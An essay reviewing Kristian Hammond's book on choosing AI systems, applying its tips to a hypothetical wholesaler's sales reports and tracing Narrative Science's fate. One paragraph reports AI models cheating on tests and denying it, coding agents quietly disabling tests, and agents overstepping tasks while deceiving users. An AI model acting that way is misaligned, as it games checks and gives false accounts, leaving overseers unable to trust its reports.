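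Hammond himself used the phrase "logic trace" in a January 2017 Computerworld column, *Artificial Intelligence: Transparency isn't just a trend*, for something any system should have if it can't explain its reasoning to users directly. His main rule was that people should not deploy a system if they cannot explain its reasoning. Ideally, a system that flags a vendor for fraud would show which features triggered the flag and why they suggest fraud, and would let the user ask about a factor it had missed. Failing that, it should identify the features that mattered. At a minimum, it should keep a record that analysts could inspect afterwards. He accepted Facebook labeling faces without any of this, but thought a bank should give applicants a reason when it refuses them a mortgage.

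Hammond's company sold machine-written explanations, so readers might suspect that he argued for transparency to help his business. He said he had built the business because he believed in transparency. That may well be true, but the mortgage example is sound whatever his motives were.

The duck calculation in the previous section was wrong, but its trace made the mistake possible to find, because anyone who saw the three ratios could ask whether they were really separate pieces of evidence. A deep learning network could also produce a complete record of its arithmetic, but a loan officer couldn't make sense of millions of multiplications.

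Large language models may not solve this problem, even though they will explain any answer in clear prose and respond to "what about X?" for as long as the user likes. The explanation is also generated text, and it need not match whatever produced the answer. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports a test of five leading models on cybersecurity tasks by the UK's AI Security Institute. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. If a model's account of what it did is unreliable, its account of why it did it deserves even less trust, because reasons are harder to report than actions.

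Many models also write out reasoning before they act, and this can be more revealing than what they tell the user later. In some of the sessions covered by *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Someone reading that reasoning could have seen that something was wrong, but would have expected the agent to leave the test enabled. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overstepped its task and used some form of deception. The catalogue includes only bad cases, so it can't show how common they are.

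Hammond ranked a conversation with the system highest and the record for auditors lowest. For language models, I am inclined to reverse the order if something other than the model records which files it opened, what it changed and which tests it ran.

### Hammond's later work on safety

In 2022 Hammond launched the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence at Northwestern. The center funds research on AI's effects in fields such as medicine and law and helps develop the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures. Morris reports that Hammond has also advised on the ethics of autonomous weapons through the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. He now worries about everyday harms, such as false details in medical notes, and says the worst thing he can imagine is people losing the ability to reason for themselves.

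## Choosing an AI system, and how the book was used

Chapter 6 gives ten tips for choosing an AI system. The first four are missing from the partial copy that circulates online. The other six cover learning, depth, fit with the company's workflow, partnership with people, communication, and the buyer's right to say "I don't understand".

Suppose, for example, that a plumbing wholesaler has 40 branches, and its analysts write a monthly sales report for each branch manager. Each report takes three hours to write. A vendor offers software that would draft all 40 overnight for £30,000 a year.

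### Six tips applied to a sales report

Tip 5 is to separate learning from other kinds of reasoning. The wholesaler should ask what the software learns, from which data, and what people have to set up by hand. A good answer might be that it learns each branch's seasonal pattern from three years of sales, while the vendor's staff write the rules for what goes into a report. From that, the wholesaler can see that a branch opened last year will likely be a problem, because it has no pattern to learn. "It learns your business" is a bad answer because it is too vague to reveal problems like this. The wholesaler should also ask what happens after an analyst corrects a draft. If the software follows written rules, it will repeat the mistake every month until someone changes the rule. That is fine as long as the vendor can say who does that and how quickly.

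Tip 6 is about depth and breadth. A broad system is no longer necessarily shallow, so the wholesaler should look at how well a product does this task rather than how many tasks it covers. A simple template would report only that sales in Hull fell by 8%. A better product would add that a single builder postponed a large order and that Hull's other customers bought more than usual. A vendor whose product can't do this may prefer to demonstrate it on sample data in which nothing unusual happens.

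For tip 7, fit with the workflow, the wholesaler needs to know how the figures get into the system, where the report appears and whose routine has to change. TechTarget's *Tableau completes acquisition of Narrative Science* cites estimates that only a quarter to a third of employees use data in their decisions. Managers who ignore the present reports are unlikely to log in to a new website for better ones. A good vendor can explain each step from the sales database to an email that managers already open. Otherwise, the wholesaler may learn only after the sale that an analyst has to export and clean 40 spreadsheets before the software can start.

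Tip 8, on partnership, raises the question of what the human partner contributes. Hammond gave a good example ten years later in Northwestern Magazine. He typed "solar eclipse March 2025" into an AI-powered search engine, which answered that the moon would cover 82% of the sun in the afternoon. The answer was wrong because it described the previous year's eclipse. Hammond caught the error because he realised that he would have heard about such an event on the news. Checking the tool took knowledge from outside its answer, so the wholesaler should have someone who knows the branches approve the drafts, and should ask the vendor how that person can correct them. If a vendor promises that nobody will need to read the drafts, the offer does not meet Tip 8.

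Even a knowledgeable reader may stop looking closely after six months of good drafts. The wholesaler could slip a wrong figure into a draft now and then to see whether anyone notices.

Tip 9 is about communication. In O'Reilly's *Kristian Hammond on truly democratizing data and the value of AI*, Hammond said that he cared about "who are my best salespeople", not what the numbers were, and that Quill could do the analysis and tell him. But the answer depends on how "best" is measured. Suppose Priya sold the most last month by giving large discounts, while Tom sold less but made the company more money. A good system states which measure it used and lets the manager ask for the other one, instead of just confidently naming Priya. Since a system's stated reasons can also be wrong, the manager should be able to check the figures behind the answer.

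Finally, tip 10 is that buyers can say they don't understand. When the book came out, Built In Chicago quoted three phrases that Hammond hoped buyers would stop accepting: "It's very complicated", "It's somewhat technical" and "It is an absolutely unique approach". Kellogg Insight, drawing on his later teaching, similarly advises leaders to distrust anyone who makes promises before answering questions about their tools in simple language. A reasonable test is whether the wholesaler's sales director can repeat the vendor's explanation to a colleague the next day.

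This tip probably does the most to protect a nervous buyer, but a simple explanation can still be false. The tip can also count against an honest vendor. If the product uses a large language model, nobody can fully explain why it produced a particular sentence, and a vendor who admits this may sound worse than one who invents a neat explanation. The wholesaler can fairly expect a plain account of what the vendor knows, what it doesn't know and how it checks the output.

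### What the six tips leave out

A vendor could satisfy tips 5 to 10 without saying how often its reports are wrong. These tips also omit security, cost and trials on the buyer's own data, though the four missing tips may cover some of this.

Accuracy is the most serious omission. The language-generation researcher Ehud Reiter writes in *Tableau buys Narrative Science* (2021) that texts for business intelligence "MUST be 100% accurate and cannot be misleading". An accuracy rate close to 100% can still leave mistakes in many reports. If each report makes 30 factual claims and the software gets 99.5% of them right, the chance that a whole report is correct is 0.995³⁰, or about 86%, assuming that the errors are independent. Five or six of the 40 managers would get a report with a mistake every month. Whether a text is misleading is harder to measure. "Boiler sales doubled" is accurate if a branch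 sold two boilers instead of one, but it would mislead a manager who was deciding how many to stock.

The wholesaler can test for both, because it has years of old sales data and the reports its analysts wrote from them. It should choose the months itself, include some awkward ones and not show them to the vendor until the trial. The trial also has to be fairly large. If analysts check 100 drafts and find no mistakes, the true share of faulty drafts could still be as high as 3% (at the usual 95% confidence level), or about one faulty report a month.

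The time spent checking drafts also affects the overall cost, though it doesn't change the vendor's price. The analysts spend 120 hours a month on the reports, which costs £50,400 a year at £35 an hour. If they need 45 minutes to check each draft, the software saves £37,800 of their time a year, and the wholesaler is £7,800 better off after paying for it. If they need an hour and a half, the software saves only £25,200, and the wholesaler loses £4,800.

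Later guides fill some of these gaps. Purdue University's *From Accessibility to Ethics* lists accuracy, bias, cost and legal issues among the things to check in an AI tool. Open Contracting Partnership's *Tips for evaluating AI proposals* advises public buyers to plan for model updates and to include rollback and incident response procedures in contracts. Planning for updates matters more now than it did for Quill, because a vendor that builds on another company's language model may switch to a new version. If it does so in June, the wholesaler's trial in March is no longer good evidence about the system it is using. On security, the wholesaler should at least find out who can read its prices and customer names, and whether the vendor will train models on them.

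The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggests in MIT Sloan asking whether a tool works as claimed and whether it could do harm even if it does. A report that correctly ranks sales staff by revenue works as claimed, but it could still do harm if the company used the ranking to decide whom to dismiss, since someone with a poor territory would rank near the bottom however well they sold.

### Whether to automate the task at all

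Hammond returned to the subject in *Best Practices for Bringing AI to the Enterprise* (Hammond, 2018), a short guide published by O'Reilly. Before giving ten best practices, he asks whether the task is genuinely data-driven, whether the company has the data, and whether it needs the scale that automation provides. The guide is for companies that can answer yes to all three questions.

These questions come at an earlier stage than tips 5 to 10, which help a buyer who is already talking to vendors. Hammond seems to have met many companies that were not ready for that. In O'Reilly's podcast *Bringing AI into the enterprise*, he described firms that were eager to get something from their data but couldn't yet say what they wanted to do. He also argued in a Harvard Business Review editorial, summarised in Northwestern University's *Hammond Writes Op-ed on Corporate Misfirings of A.I. Intelligence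 Teams & Strategy*, that companies were rushing to hire AI teams without first understanding their business problems.

The question about data-driven tasks is the least obvious of the three. Hammond explained in the podcast that a decision can look data-driven to everyone in an organisation but depend on what two or three people remember. Those few people look at the data, recall one of perhaps 2,000 past cases and decide.

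The wholesaler's reports could easily contain some of this. Suppose an analyst writes every August that the fall in sales in Hull is nothing to worry about, because she remembers that the town's largest builder closes for the holidays. The database holds the sales figures but not the reason for the fall. Software could take over the figures and comparisons, but the reassurance would have to come from the analyst or from someone who had written down what she knows. Tips 5 to 10 might not reveal this problem, because they focus on the product and the difficulty is in the task.

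The wholesaler passes the other two tests more easily. It has the sales data, except for the new branch's, and 40 reports a month is enough work to be worth automating. A firm that wrote one report a month for its board would have failed the test of scale in 2018. It might pass today because a general language model needs much less setup, although somebody would still have to check the result.

### The sponsor's interest

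Hammond wanted to protect buyers from sales pitches, but the book was also part of Narrative Science's pitch for its own product, Quill. It names Quill as the kind of system its readers need, and tip 9 favours products that communicate in language, which was what the company sold. Narrative Science ended its launch announcement with a description of Quill, saying that it "does what data visualizations cannot" and produces "perfectly written narratives".

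The bias is easiest to see in the assumption behind tip 9. Written reports are good for explaining why sales in Hull fell, but a sorted table or a chart is usually quicker to read when comparing 40 branches. Reiter, who works on language generation himself, treats it as an open research question which findings software should put into words and which it should show in a picture. A buyer can correct for the bias by asking which form of output, including a chart, would suit each decision.

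The three questions in the O'Reilly guide also suited the company's interests. Hammond was still its chief scientist in 2018, and Quill was made for customers with a data-driven task, plenty of data and a need for scale. But the questions are good ones, and they would have ruled out some customers.

It is less clear how well Narrative Science met its own standard of plain answers. Reiter wrote in 2021 that he knew very little about its technology and had learned little from the marketing on its website. He had learned more about two other firms, Ax Semantics and Yseop, partly by talking to their staff. Reiter was not a neutral observer, because he had confidential knowledge of a competitor, Arria, and Narrative Science may well have told its customers more than it put on its website. Still, readers of the book who wanted to know how Quill worked had good reason to apply tip 10 to Narrative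 Science itself.

### Who used the book

Most of the evidence about the book's circulation comes from people with a reason to promote it. Narrative Science's launch announcement gave no figures for printed copies or downloads. Mary Grace Glascott, who managed the company's product and content marketing, told Built In Chicago that "the every day Joe" could understand the book. But she expected it to appeal more to people whose job was to bring something new to their company, a description that also fits Quill's likely buyers.

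The book seems to have had readers outside the company. The blogger discussed its treatment of black boxes in August 2015. On 1 February 2017, Chris Preimesberger of the trade magazine eWeek published "Best Practices for Enterprises Planning to Adopt AI", with a slide show based on Hammond's material for the book. Northwestern University, Hammond's employer, then publicised the article. So a journalist still thought the advice worth reprinting 18 months after the launch, when much else written about AI in 2015 was out of date. This is some evidence that the trade press found the tips useful, but not that anyone bought a better system because of them.

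### What became of Narrative Science

In 2019 Narrative Science replaced Quill as its main product with Lexio, which business users could run themselves. By then many makers of analytics software had added simple language generation to their products, and Doug Henschen, an analyst at Constellation Research, told TechTarget that this had put pressure on Quill's price. Microsoft added a similar feature, Smart Narrative, to its Power BI software in 2020.

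Narrative Science's chief executive, Stuart Frankel, announced its sale to Salesforce on 15 November 2021, according to TechTarget's *Salesforce to buy Narrative Science, roll it into Tableau*. The deal closed in mid-December, and the companies did not disclose the price. GeekWire's *Data storytelling company Narrative Science will join Tableau via Salesforce acquisition* reported that the company had about 75 employees and had raised $43 million from investors. Salesforce made it part of Tableau, its data visualisation business, and stopped selling Narrative Science's products separately. Tableau's *Bringing insights to the masses* said that customers would be able to choose a chart, a written story or both.

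The sale left some customers in an awkward position because Narrative Science had worked with several of Tableau's competitors, including Qlik and Microsoft. Tableau's executives told Henschen that they meant to honour the existing agreements, but nobody outside the company knew for how long. A business that had followed the book's advice and fitted its reports into a competitor's software would have needed a contract that covered a sale of Narrative Science.
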